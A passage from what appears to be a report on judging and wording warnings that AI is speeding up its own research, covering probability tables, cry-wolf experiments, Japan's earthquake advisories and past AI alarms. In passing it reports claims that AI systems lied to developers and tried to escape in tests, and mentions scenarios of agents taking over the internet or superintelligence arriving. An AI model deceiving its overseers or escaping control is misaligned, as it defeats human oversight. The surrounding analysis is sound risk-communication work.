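|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 5% | 5% |
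| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 30% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% |
| Any number | approaches 100% | stays below 35% |

Once the holder has more than two or three indicators of this kind, it learns almost nothing from another, and far more from finding out whether the jump happened. If it can rule the jump out, two indicators give a probability of 65%, and three give 92%. A laboratory with a dozen internal charts should therefore look for an error they share before it makes a thirteenth.

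### Probability and confidence

A holder also needs to know how much new evidence could change its probability estimate. In this report, the less the estimate could change, the higher the holder's confidence. Two holders can give the same probability with very different confidence.

Suppose both holders put the chance of acceleration at 20%. The first can still run the good test from the earlier example about waiting, which would raise its estimate to 69% if positive and lower it to about 3% if negative. The second has only that example's weaker test left, which would move its estimate only to 33% if positive or 12.5% if negative. The second holder is much more confident in its 20%, although it is no surer that acceleration is happening.

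When confidence is low, it can make sense to run the test before warning, if the result will come soon enough. But treating a 20% chance as zero is a mistake. People who call the evidence "too uncertain to report" often make it, and it can easily lead to false reassurance.

If a holder has set its probability honestly, its present estimate should equal the average of the estimates it would reach after each possible result of the next test, weighted by how likely each result is. The first holder has a 26% chance of moving to 69% and a 74% chance of moving to about 3%, which averages to 20%. If someone at a laboratory says the chance is 20% but fully expects the next results to raise it, their real estimate is already higher than 20%.

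A reader's confidence in a report's conclusion also depends on what they know from other sources. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible report that the model was automating an important field of research.

### Five checks before a warning

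The checks below start with the one that takes the fewest resources. Each check supports a stronger claim than the one before, and whoever holds the evidence can stop when it is strong enough for the action they plan to take.

1. **Rule out a change in measurement.** The holder should score old and new models on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same rule on cheating. It should then leave out the most influential tasks and try another reasonable way of fitting the curve. For an average over several companies or teams, it should look at each one separately. If the bend survives, the holder has an unexplained change. This is enough to ask someone to check it in confidence, but usually not enough for a public warning.

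2. **Look for a second source that could be wrong for different reasons.** Another chart from the same laboratory's records seldom qualifies, and neither does an outside opinion based on the same charts. Results from another laboratory, or an evaluator's own tests, are better. With a second source, the holder has good evidence that models really are improving faster. In the example, the probability of acceleration is then 46% if the sources are independent and 30% if one jump could explain both.

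3. **Check that output has risen, and not only activity.** Money spent on agents, lines of code and the share of work that AI leads are all activity. A better measure is how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability is falling. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish this, along with their spending on each research input and the share of technical advances that AI produces. If output has risen by more than extra staff and computing power can explain, the holder has evidence of faster research. To show that AI is the cause, a laboratory could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of AI labour and compare their results, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

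4. **Seek a hostile review.** The reviewer should expect the claim to be wrong, see the raw data and be free to publish. METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows how useful this can be, since it found a miscounted answer in a survey of only 16 people. It also took about seven weeks, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not remove anything. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, and METR itself said the public should not treat that evaluation as robust oversight. A claim that survives a truly independent review is one that specialists can take seriously even if they can't see all the evidence.

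5. **Ask what would happen next if the claim were false.** The holder should write down the answer before the next results arrive. If one unusual model caused the bend, later models should return to the old slope. If agents are only picking low-hanging fruit, improvements should come quickly for a few months and then dry up. If progress is faster only on tasks that software can check, scores on messier work should hardly move. When several of these predictions have failed, the holder has evidence that the faster pace is lasting as well as real, which is the most that anyone can have without waiting for years.

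The fifth check takes the longest to pass, and anyone who insists on passing it before warning will often warn too late. Failing it doesn't justify an all-clear. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that AI development can begin to amplify itself before anyone can see it accelerate, and that rapid progress can also occur without such amplification.

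METR's November assessment of Anthropic passed only some of these checks. The bend was in test scores, which are output, and public data had persuaded at least one sceptic. But the redactions prevented a full outside review, and nobody had yet ruled out a one-off jump. The next few Claude models should help to settle the question. Their scores should keep rising at about twice the old rate if METR's best guess is right, but at only about 1.4 times the old rate if Ord's reading is right.

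## How to word a warning that will probably not come true

A holder who has tested the evidence may still think AI acceleration is only 20% or 30% likely. A warning can be worth giving at that probability, but most such warnings will prove false. How a warning is worded affects whether people act now and whether they listen next time. Experiments suggest telling people both what to do and how likely the threat is.

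### Advice or a probability

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play a 100-round game. In each round, students could pay to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of them and 75 for the other half. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%, so a student who knew only this average should have paid if protection cost 25 tokens and taken the risk if it cost 75. A forecast helped mainly by showing when that choice was wrong.

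At each price, one group of 30 students got no forecast, another saw the exact probability of a loss, a third got only advice ("take the cost" or "take the risk"), and a fourth got both the probability and the advice. The advice always followed the cost-loss rule. The table shows how often students took the best action, with results for the 25-token price first.

| Forecast | When the usual action was best | When switching was best |
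|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 77% | 28%, 22% |
| Advice only | 87%, 86% | 68%, 62% |
| Probability only | 78%, 81% | 94%, 88% |
| Both | 83%, 83% | 91%, 82% |

Advice alone worked best at keeping students to their usual action. But when it was time to switch, they ignored it about a third of the time, while students who saw the probability usually switched. Giving both the advice and the probability kept most of the benefit of each. A warning about AI acceleration asks people to change what they usually do, so the results for switching matter more here.

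False alarms partly explain the difference. Every type of forecast produced some cry-wolf effect, but plain advice produced the largest. Bolton and Katok estimate that each earlier forecast that had turned out wrong lowered the odds of switching by about 5% among students who saw probabilities and 9% among those who got only advice. If 80% of students would have switched at first, ten wrong forecasts would reduce that to about 70% with probabilities and 61% with advice alone, leaving aside what students learned from experience. Bolton and Katok suggest that forecasts lose more credibility the more they understate the real uncertainty. "Take the cost" sounds certain, so a round without a loss makes it look wrong, whereas a student who saw "80%" should expect some rounds like that.

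Explaining the method helped less than giving the estimate. In a follow-up study with 118 students, telling some of them exactly how the researchers calculated the advice slightly reduced the cry-wolf effect but did not make them significantly more likely to follow the advice. A laboratory that describes its careful review process but leaves out its estimate should therefore not expect much benefit.

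### Stating the odds or giving fewer warnings

Roulston and Smith's model suggested that forecasters could keep people's trust by warning only at higher probabilities. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared this approach with stating the probability. The study analysed the decisions of 354 students who each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

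A computerised aid recommended salting when the probability reached a set threshold, which differed between groups. Some students also saw the probability itself. The researchers scored compliance by comparing students' decisions with those of a control group that got no advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Aid recommends salting at | Share of those recommendations that proved false | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
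|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The aid that issued warnings most readily got less compliance than the one set at the correct 20%, which is a cry-wolf effect. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the effect as moderate. Raising the setting from 20% to 30% avoided 11 false alarms but did not significantly improve compliance, trust or decision quality. With the setting at 20%, stating the probability improved compliance and decision quality, and probably trust. Across all four settings, students who saw probabilities rated their trust at 2.74 out of 6, compared with 2.49 for those who got advice alone.

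Neither group trusted the forecasts much. The false alarm ratio varied only between 53% and 68%, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to an aid that was nearly always right. Still, someone with evidence about AI will probably have a false alarm ratio in that range or higher. Stating the probability also has a practical advantage over raising the threshold for warning, because the person doesn't have to stay silent about any real threats.

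Stating a probability also protects the person who gives the warning. In another study by Caviola and colleagues, people considered someone whose warning had not come true more trustworthy and less to blame if that person had said how likely the risk was.

### Do politicians need a plain answer?

One objection to stating probabilities in a warning is that hedged language doesn't persuade politicians to act. A minister busy with other problems may hear "a 30% chance" as "probably not". Opponents of any action will point out that even the people giving the warning think it probably won't come true. On this view, anyone who wants a government to act should say that AI acceleration is coming and put the probabilities in an appendix.

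The results on switching count against this objection, because students who saw probabilities switched more readily than those who got plain advice. But they don't fully answer it. When protection cost 75 tokens, the rule was to switch to it only if a loss was more than 75% likely, so those students were responding to probabilities that sounded alarming.

When protection cost 25 tokens, which is closer to the case of AI, paying was the right choice at any probability above 25%. Students who got advice paid 87% of the time when they should have, compared with 78% for those who saw only the probability. An earlier version of the salting experiment found something similar. When the chance of freezing was 17–23% and salting was just worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less than those who did not. So the objection is right that people who see only a low probability may do nothing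 when they should act.

The remedy is to hedge the forecast but not the request. For example, forecasters could tell a minister, "We think there is a 30% chance that AI has doubled the pace of research, and we ask you to check our data by 31 January." The minister would know exactly what to do, and the forecasters would not have claimed to be certain. Many officials telephoned forecasters for advice during Hurricane Elena, which suggests that officials want this kind of help.

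The students were not politicians and were playing for a few dollars, so real ministers may respond differently. Exaggerating might well get more action from a minister the first time, but the experiments suggest it would make the second warning less effective, and specialists who can read the evidence would notice the exaggeration immediately.

### Japan's megaquake advisories

On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off southern Japan, near the Nankai Trough, where a very large earthquake could kill hundreds of thousands of people. That evening the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first Nankai Trough megaquake advisory. Officials put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the next week at about one in several hundred, several times the usual level. They asked people in 29 prefectures to check their emergency supplies and escape routes, but otherwise to carry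 on as normal.

The megaquake did not come, and the government ended its request for extra care after a week, as planned. During that week, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, railways slowed some bullet trains, and shoppers stripped shelves of bottled water. Several resorts closed their beaches at the height of the summer holidays, and hotels lost bookings. Many of these precautions went beyond what officials had asked of residents. The government had largely left towns and businesses to decide what extra care meant, so one town might close its beach while another did not.

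Japan has a similar system for its northern coast and issued an advisory there in December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. No megaquake followed. It issued another in April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake, this time with exact figures. The chance of a megaquake in the next week or so was 1%, up from the usual 0.1%, according to Associated Press' *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026). Officials said this was not a prediction. They asked residents of 182 towns to prepare while continuing their daily lives, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told people to confirm their shelters and evacuation routes and check their emergency bags.

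This wording is about as good as a low-probability warning gets. It makes clear that the danger is ten times greater than usual and that there is still a 99% chance of nothing happening. The request also suits the probability, because by the cost-loss rule a 1% chance justifies checking an emergency bag but probably not cancelling a holiday.

News reports did not always include the figures. Kent and Asada (2026), in *Tsunami advisory lifted after Japan earthquake but warnings issued*, gave both numbers but described the risk as "slightly heightened", which fits the rise of 0.9 percentage points better than the tenfold increase. Ada Derana's *Alert for potential mega-quake in Japan issued, tsunami warnings still in effect* (2026), a same-day report based on the broadcaster NHK, mentioned only "an increased probability". *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* predicts that the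 media will lose the probabilities when they retell a warning. A holder can make this less likely by putting the number in the first sentence, together with the usual level and the request.

It is not yet known whether people will keep responding to the advisories. If each has a 1% chance of coming true, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 20 will. Residents may come to see them as a routine part of any large earthquake, and almost nobody can tell from experience whether the true chance was 1%, 0.1% or zero.

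### When silence is informative

A holder's wording also affects what people conclude when the holder gives no warning. If it has never promised to warn, its silence may mean that it has seen nothing to warn about, or that its lawyers objected to a warning. A promise to warn makes silence stronger evidence that there is nothing to warn about. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, show mathematically how such a promise can prevent a panic.

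Their simplest example works like a run on a bank with two depositors. The bank may be sound or doomed whatever they do, or it may be fragile and fail if either of them withdraws. Withdrawing now pays 1. Leaving the money in pays 2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. Each depositor would leave the money in if the other did. But if each expects the other to withdraw, both will, and a fragile bank that could have survived will fail.

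Now suppose a regulator promises to give an alert tomorrow if, and only if, failure has become unavoidable. A depositor who waits and withdraws after an alert gets 1 − c, where c is the cost of the delay. If g is the probability that the bank is sound, a depositor who waits can expect at least

2g + (1 − g)(1 − c)

even if the other runs immediately. This is better than withdrawing now when

c < g / (1 − g)

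If there is a 10% chance that the bank is sound, waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than about 0.11, so both depositors wait. Nobody runs on a fragile bank, and the regulator gives an alert only if the bank was doomed from the start. When no alert comes, the depositors know the bank can survive and leave their money in. Announcing at the beginning that the bank was not doomed would not have been enough, because each depositor could still have feared that the other would run.

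The closest parallel in AI is a race between laboratories. Each may cut its safety checks because it fears that the other's progress is accelerating. If both trusted an evaluator to tell them promptly when acceleration began, each might be willing to wait. But Basak and Zhou show that the promise of a prompt warning works only when waiting does little harm, and a laboratory may think that even a month's delay would leave it permanently behind. The regulator in their bank-run model must also make few mistakes. If it often fails to give an alert, depositors have less reason to wait for one, and a false alert can cause the run it was supposed to prevent.

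The timing is different too. The regulator gives an alert once disaster is unavoidable, so that people can protect themselves, whereas someone with evidence of AI acceleration wants to warn while others can still prevent harm. *Informational Puts* (2024), a related mathematical paper that considers more kinds of coordination problem, finds that silence backed by a credible promise to inform people is often enough. But if people are already so pessimistic that they would act badly whatever others did, they need early and precise information.

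How much silence should reassure people depends on whether they believe the promise. Suppose there is a 20% chance of acceleration, and everyone knows an evaluator is running the good test from the earlier example about waiting. If the evaluator is certain to publish a positive result, silence lowers the probability to about 3%. If people think there is only an even chance that it would publish, the probability falls only to 13%. If it would never publish, the probability stays at 20%.

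A useful promise to publish needs a date and a trigger, such as "we will publish our estimate by 1 March, and sooner if it goes above 40%". An evaluator that needs a laboratory's permission to publish can't credibly make this promise. Before it begins work, it should obtain the right to announce at least its estimate, even if the laboratory can still redact the evidence.

### A specimen warning

The warning below is invented. It is dated 1 December 2026 and comes from an evaluator with access to the internal data of a laboratory, Company A.

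| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Company A's models will improve at least twice as fast in the first half of 2027 as they did in the company's fastest sustained period before AI did much of its research. AI will be the main cause. |
| Probability | 30%. In June 2026 we put it at 10%. |
| Confidence | Low. Test scores from the company's next two models could raise our estimate to about 60% or lower it to about 10%. |
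| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027. |
| Evidence we can share | On a fixed set of tests, three unreleased models improved twice as fast as the old trend. One unusually large training run may explain part of this. Two outside reviewers have seen the scores, and one doubts that the faster pace will last. We are withholding details of the training methods because they could help other companies go faster. |
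| Request | We ask the national AI safety institute to check our data by 31 January. We are not asking any company to stop training. |
| Review date | We will publish a new estimate on 1 March 2027, even if it has not changed. |
| Withdrawal | We will withdraw this warning early if the next two models return to the old trend, or if anyone finds an error that explains the rise. Otherwise it expires on 30 June, and the two reviewers will announce by 31 August whether the claim was true. |

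The claim covers only six months because nobody could check by June whether a faster pace would last for years. It also names a cause, so if the pace doubled because Company A hired thousands of people, the warning would be wrong.

The 30% probability is consistent with the confidence statement if the next two models have a 40% chance of raising the estimate to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%, because the weighted average is then 30%. Stating the June estimate of 10% gives readers a baseline, as Japan's comparison with normal times does.

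Stating the period that a probability covers prevents a common misunderstanding. A reader of *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* points out that the boy might mean there is a 5% chance that a wolf is in the village now, or a 5% chance each evening that one will come. The two claims call for different responses, because the second implies about a 79% chance of at least one wolf within a month.

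The request fits the probability because, with the invented values used earlier, a 30% chance justified asking for verification but not for a halt. Adding that no company needs to stop training makes the limits of the request clear. Japanese resorts had to guess at such limits in 2024.

A warning can end because its period is over or because the evidence for it no longer holds, and the audience should be told which. On 16 October 2026 the Japan Meteorological Agency's automatic system wrongly estimated a distant magnitude 6.9 earthquake at magnitude 9.9 and warned much of the country to expect strong shaking. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the agency cancelled the alert eight minutes later. The Nankai advisory of 2024, by contrast, expired, and officials had no error to correct. An evaluator who writes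 the conditions for withdrawal in advance makes it easier for everyone to tell these two endings apart.

A warning this specific gives critics more to attack. They will quote the reviewer who has doubts, and Company A's lawyers may object to nearly every line. If the company won't let the evaluator share any evidence, the evaluator can still publish the other seven parts and say that readers must take its estimate on trust.

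### "We cannot rule out"

Many experts would be more comfortable writing, "We cannot rule out that AI will soon speed up its own development." This is true whether the probability is 90% or 0.1%. The expert can claim to have warned everyone if acceleration follows, and can say they never predicted it if it doesn't. This protects them from blame, but the audience can't use the sentence to decide what to do, and no later event could show that it was wrong.

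A warning that a cautious expert would write with or without any worrying results is very weak evidence, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The November 2026 News On Japan headline *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* has the same weakness. It appeared after an earthquake in Aichi Prefecture renewed fears about the Nankai Trough, but it would have been equally true on any other day.

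Adding urgency doesn't make a warning much easier to check. Anthropic's statement in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold at least referred to a defined level of progress, but it gave no probability or date. If the company had still been below the threshold a year later, its critics and defenders could have argued indefinitely about whether the statement was a false alarm.

"We cannot rule it out" is a proper answer to someone who wants a promise that there is no danger. But it needs a number, because it can turn into reassurance as other people pass it on, as happened before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A forecaster who can't settle on one number can give a range, such as "between 10% and 40%". This is vague, but people can still check it, because if nine out of ten such warnings came true, the range was too low.

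## How to keep credibility after a wrong call

A holder that honestly warns of events with a 20% or 30% chance of happening will find that most of them don't happen. Critics will then accuse it of crying wolf, and sometimes they will be right. The best response depends on why the warning failed, since bad luck, a faulty test and an exaggerated statement need different remedies. It can also be hard to tell whether a warning has failed, as the AI warnings of the past seven years show.

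### AI alarms from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had not said how likely misuse was or when it would happen, so it had made no prediction that could be proved wrong, but people still cite GPT-2 as the harmless model that was supposedly too dangerous to release. The precaution also did little harm, since it mostly delayed access to a text generator by nine months.

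In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory announced such a pause, and much more powerful models followed without a catastrophe. The letter had not predicted a catastrophe by any date, but it asked for an immediate halt without giving a probability, so readers had to guess how likely the signatories thought a disaster was. With the invented values used earlier, a halt was worth requesting only if the probability of disaster was above 36%. Someone who asks for a halt without giving a number will therefore sound as if they think disaster is fairly likely, and soon.

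AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is easier to check. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company and develops into superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, during 2027. The authors have since moved their dates both later and earlier. They moved them later during 2025, and in January 2026 the group published a post to correct common misunderstandings about the changes. By February, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected full automation of coding in 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

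The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than expected. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%. Nobody can say whether AI 2027 was a false alarm until the end of 2027.

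The warnings of September 2026 are also unsettled. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Népszava's *Átveheti az internet feletti hatalmat az AI akár 6-12 hónapon belül*. This warning has a deadline, but it only describes what agents could do. If September 2027 passes without such a takeover, Amodei's defenders can say that agents had the ability and nobody used it that way. The same month, 22 researchers warned in a paper of an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes a rapid series of improvements to AI. In some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported.

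New evidence is mixed. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that METR's best guess was that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but that OpenAI published richer data in November and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have relied on tidy tests. He writes that the length of real task AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. The faster and slower findings could both be correct, because the two companies may be progressing at different speeds and a model can improve faster on tests than at ordinary work.

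### Crying wolf and marketing

Critics make two separate accusations against people who warn about AI, that they are bad at judging danger and that they are dishonest. Jones (2026) makes both in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. He writes that technology executives have predicted mass unemployment and unimaginable risks for years and that none of it has happened. He calls their warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that advertises how powerful the product is. In *Some of All Fears*, the American commentator Sharp (2026) accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the September discussion "absurd and irresponsible".

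Several of the clearest failed predictions Jones cites were promises with dates rather than warnings. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that someone would walk on Mars within ten. Most of the AI warnings Jones mentions had no date or one that has not arrived, including an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. This makes the accusation of crying wolf premature. It also supports the complaint that people who warn about AI have often said too little to be proved wrong.

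*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts AI at the end of a long list of failed panics that includes overpopulation and peak oil. One of his examples is a pundit's 2019 forecast that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, whereas Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is an odd choice, because the pandemic arrived within about a year. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was at worst exaggerated.

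The accusation that the warnings are marketing is based on who would benefit from them. The investor Michael Burry argues that a slowdown would protect the largest companies from smaller rivals and help them sell AI as enormously powerful, according to VICE's *Why One of AI's Biggest CEOs Is Suddenly Asking the Industry to Slow Down*. Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) notes that the warnings came as the race was becoming very expensive. The five largest computing companies had issued about $170 billion of debt so far in 2026, up from about $35 billion a year in 2020–24. The editorial says it is too early to conclude that the expense explains the change of tone.

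Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* responds to the claim that the fear of AI is invented by arguing that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Some of the loudest warnings come from people who left AI companies, and Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, long before he had a company. This is a strong reply, but sincere people can be wrong. A company can also sincerely fear AI and still time its warnings with its share price in mind.

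Jones says the public is becoming more suspicious, but researchers would need to measure any loss of trust. They could show a random half of a survey sample the record of earlier AI warnings, give everyone the same new warning and compare the two groups' responses. The reaction in September is weak evidence that earlier alarms had not stopped people from paying attention. Formosa Deportiva's *Too little, too late* reports that within days, lawmakers in London and Washington were demanding restrictions and rival companies had backed some of Amodei's ideas, though President Trump said people were "bringing up things that won't happen".

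*Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), a web page that accompanies a book calling for a halt to frontier AI, describes another way for warnings to lose their effect. It says that when AI systems lied to their developers and tried to escape in tests, the public response was "a collective shrug", and that the next attempt is less newsworthy because people have heard about the last one. If that is right, even correct warnings can tire an audience when nothing follows from them, and a better record of accuracy would not help much.

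### Forecasts that progress overtook

Some well-known AI forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated when computing would become cheap enough for AI to transform the economy. According to a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at the real one. Her figure came mostly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. Cotra had said she was least sure of this part of her estimate.

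METR's November report surprised many specialists, including people at METR. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

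The same people can also overestimate progress on one question and underestimate it on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected the best score on a well-known coding test to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%. The respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, according to the AI Futures Project.

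Forecasts that underestimate AI acceleration rarely embarrass anyone, because nobody evacuates or halts anything in response. Yet a ministry that delays hiring inspectors because experts expect little speed-up this year can lose more if those experts are wrong than it would from a false alarm. An organization that issues warnings should therefore review its record for warnings it didn't give as well as those that proved false.

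### Why a warning failed

Suppose the deadline passes and the event has not happened. There are four common explanations, and they leave different traces.

| Explanation | How to recognise it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate was sound and the likelier outcome happened | Reviewers who see only the evidence available at the time reach a similar probability | Nothing |
| A measurement was wrong | The reading changes when someone repeats or corrects it | The measurement, and every estimate that relied on it |
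| The message was overstated | The public statement was stronger than the private estimate of the same date | The wording, and who approves it |
| People averted the threat | Somebody took a specific action in time, and harm appeared where nobody did | Nothing, but publish the evidence |

The AI Futures Project found an error in a graph it had published with AI 2027. METR's time horizons at 80% success have grown at only 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that was supposed to have produced it. The forecast was therefore about 50% too fast judged by the graph, but almost exactly right judged by the model. A grader should use the graph for the public record, since that is what readers saw, and the model for deciding what to repair. The model may not need much repair on this point.

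The title of AI 2027 also caused trouble because readers could easily take it as a prediction that everything would happen in 2027. That may be why its authors had to explain in January how their forecasts had changed.

A holder should accept bad luck as the explanation for a wrong call only after ruling out the others, because it is the most comfortable explanation and the hardest to disprove. Outside reviewers should re-estimate the probability using the record the holder made at the time, since hindsight can distort later accounts.

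### When the warning changes the outcome

Before 2000, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that machines would confuse 2000 with 1900. Programmers spent more than a decade correcting code. An international centre tracked each country's progress, and the United States and Russia worked together to prevent a fault in either country's early-warning system from starting a nuclear war. The date passed with few serious failures, and many people concluded that the Y2K bug had been a false alarm.

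Engineers found the Y2K fault in working software and fixed it, so the fault was real, but it is less clear how much damage they prevented. Italy and South Korea prepared far less than the United States and also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had already corrected, so their experience doesn't clearly show what would have happened without any repairs.

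*Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) models a forecaster whose forecast affects the outcome it predicts, as when a central bank changes interest rates in response to an inflation forecast. The forecaster wants to minimize the average squared error but does not know how strongly the decision-maker will react.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose AI will speed up research by 100% if nobody intervenes. The government will either ignore the forecast or reduce the speed-up by two percentage points for every point forecast, and the two reactions are equally likely. If the forecast is 50%, the speed-up will be 100% or zero, so the forecast is right on average. If the forecast is 40%, the speed-up will be 100% or 20%. The average is then 60%, and the forecast is 20 points too low on average. Yet the average squared error is 2,000 for the lower forecast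 and 2,500 for the other. In general, if θ is the outcome without any intervention and the reaction per point forecast has mean m and variance v, the best forecast is

θ(1 + m) / ((1 + m)² + v)

With θ = 100, m = 1 and v = 1, this is 40. A rational, honest forecaster can therefore be wrong in the same direction year after year. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that US Federal Reserve staff forecasts have had persistent errors of this kind, though they don't claim that feedback is the only reason.

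A holder shouldn't copy this forecaster, because shading an estimate to improve its score would hide part of the danger. It should publish a conditional forecast, such as "a 30% chance of a doubling by June if nobody slows training". If a company then slows its training, the condition has not been met, so the forecast was neither right nor wrong.

"Our warning worked" is also a tempting excuse, so the claim needs evidence of a specific action that somebody took, and preferably a comparison with a place where nobody did. The signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause can't claim that a pause prevented harm, because no pause happened. If regulators slowed one AI laboratory in 2027 and the others carried on, the others' pace would be the best available evidence of what the regulators had prevented.

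### What a short record can prove

If someone warns of five independent events and correctly gives each a 20% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For ten such events it is 11%, so a run of false alarms of either length would be fairly ordinary bad luck.

Now compare an exaggerator, who also says 20% but whose threats come true only 5% of the time.

| Warnings, all failed | Chance if threats really come true 20% of the time | Chance for the exaggerator | Likelihood ratio |
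|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 5.6 |

Someone who initially thought the holder was equally likely to be sound or an exaggerator should put the chance of an exaggerator at 63% after three failures, 70% after five and 85% after ten. A long run of failures therefore counts against a holder but doesn't prove that the holder is an exaggerator.

Fifty forecasts test a forecaster much better than a single warning does. If each gives a 20% chance, a sound forecaster should see about ten of the events happen, while one who exaggerates a 5% chance to 20% should see two or three. Counting a forecaster as sound if six or more events happen would misjudge either of them less than 5% of the time. Nobody will issue fifty warnings of AI acceleration, but a laboratory or evaluator could easily make fifty smaller forecasts a year. It could forecast the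 next model's score on a fixed test, how many research tasks will need human correction next month, or whether an apparent bend in a graph will still be there after results from two more models are added.

Each forecast needs a probability, a date and a rule for deciding what happened. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% can expect an average score of 0.16 by reporting 20%, 0.25 by reporting 50% and 0.20 by reporting zero, so exaggeration and false reassurance both worsen the expected score.

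The forecasts also have to be reasonably independent, since fifty predictions about one model can all fail for the same reason. Success on small questions may not carry over to the large one. A team could predict test scores very well for years and still misjudge whether AI was speeding up research, particularly if Naam is right that tests are a poor guide to real work. But outsiders can learn more from a good record on small forecasts than from two famous alarms, because the record shows that events the team gives a 20% chance happen roughly 20% of the time.

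### Three records in public

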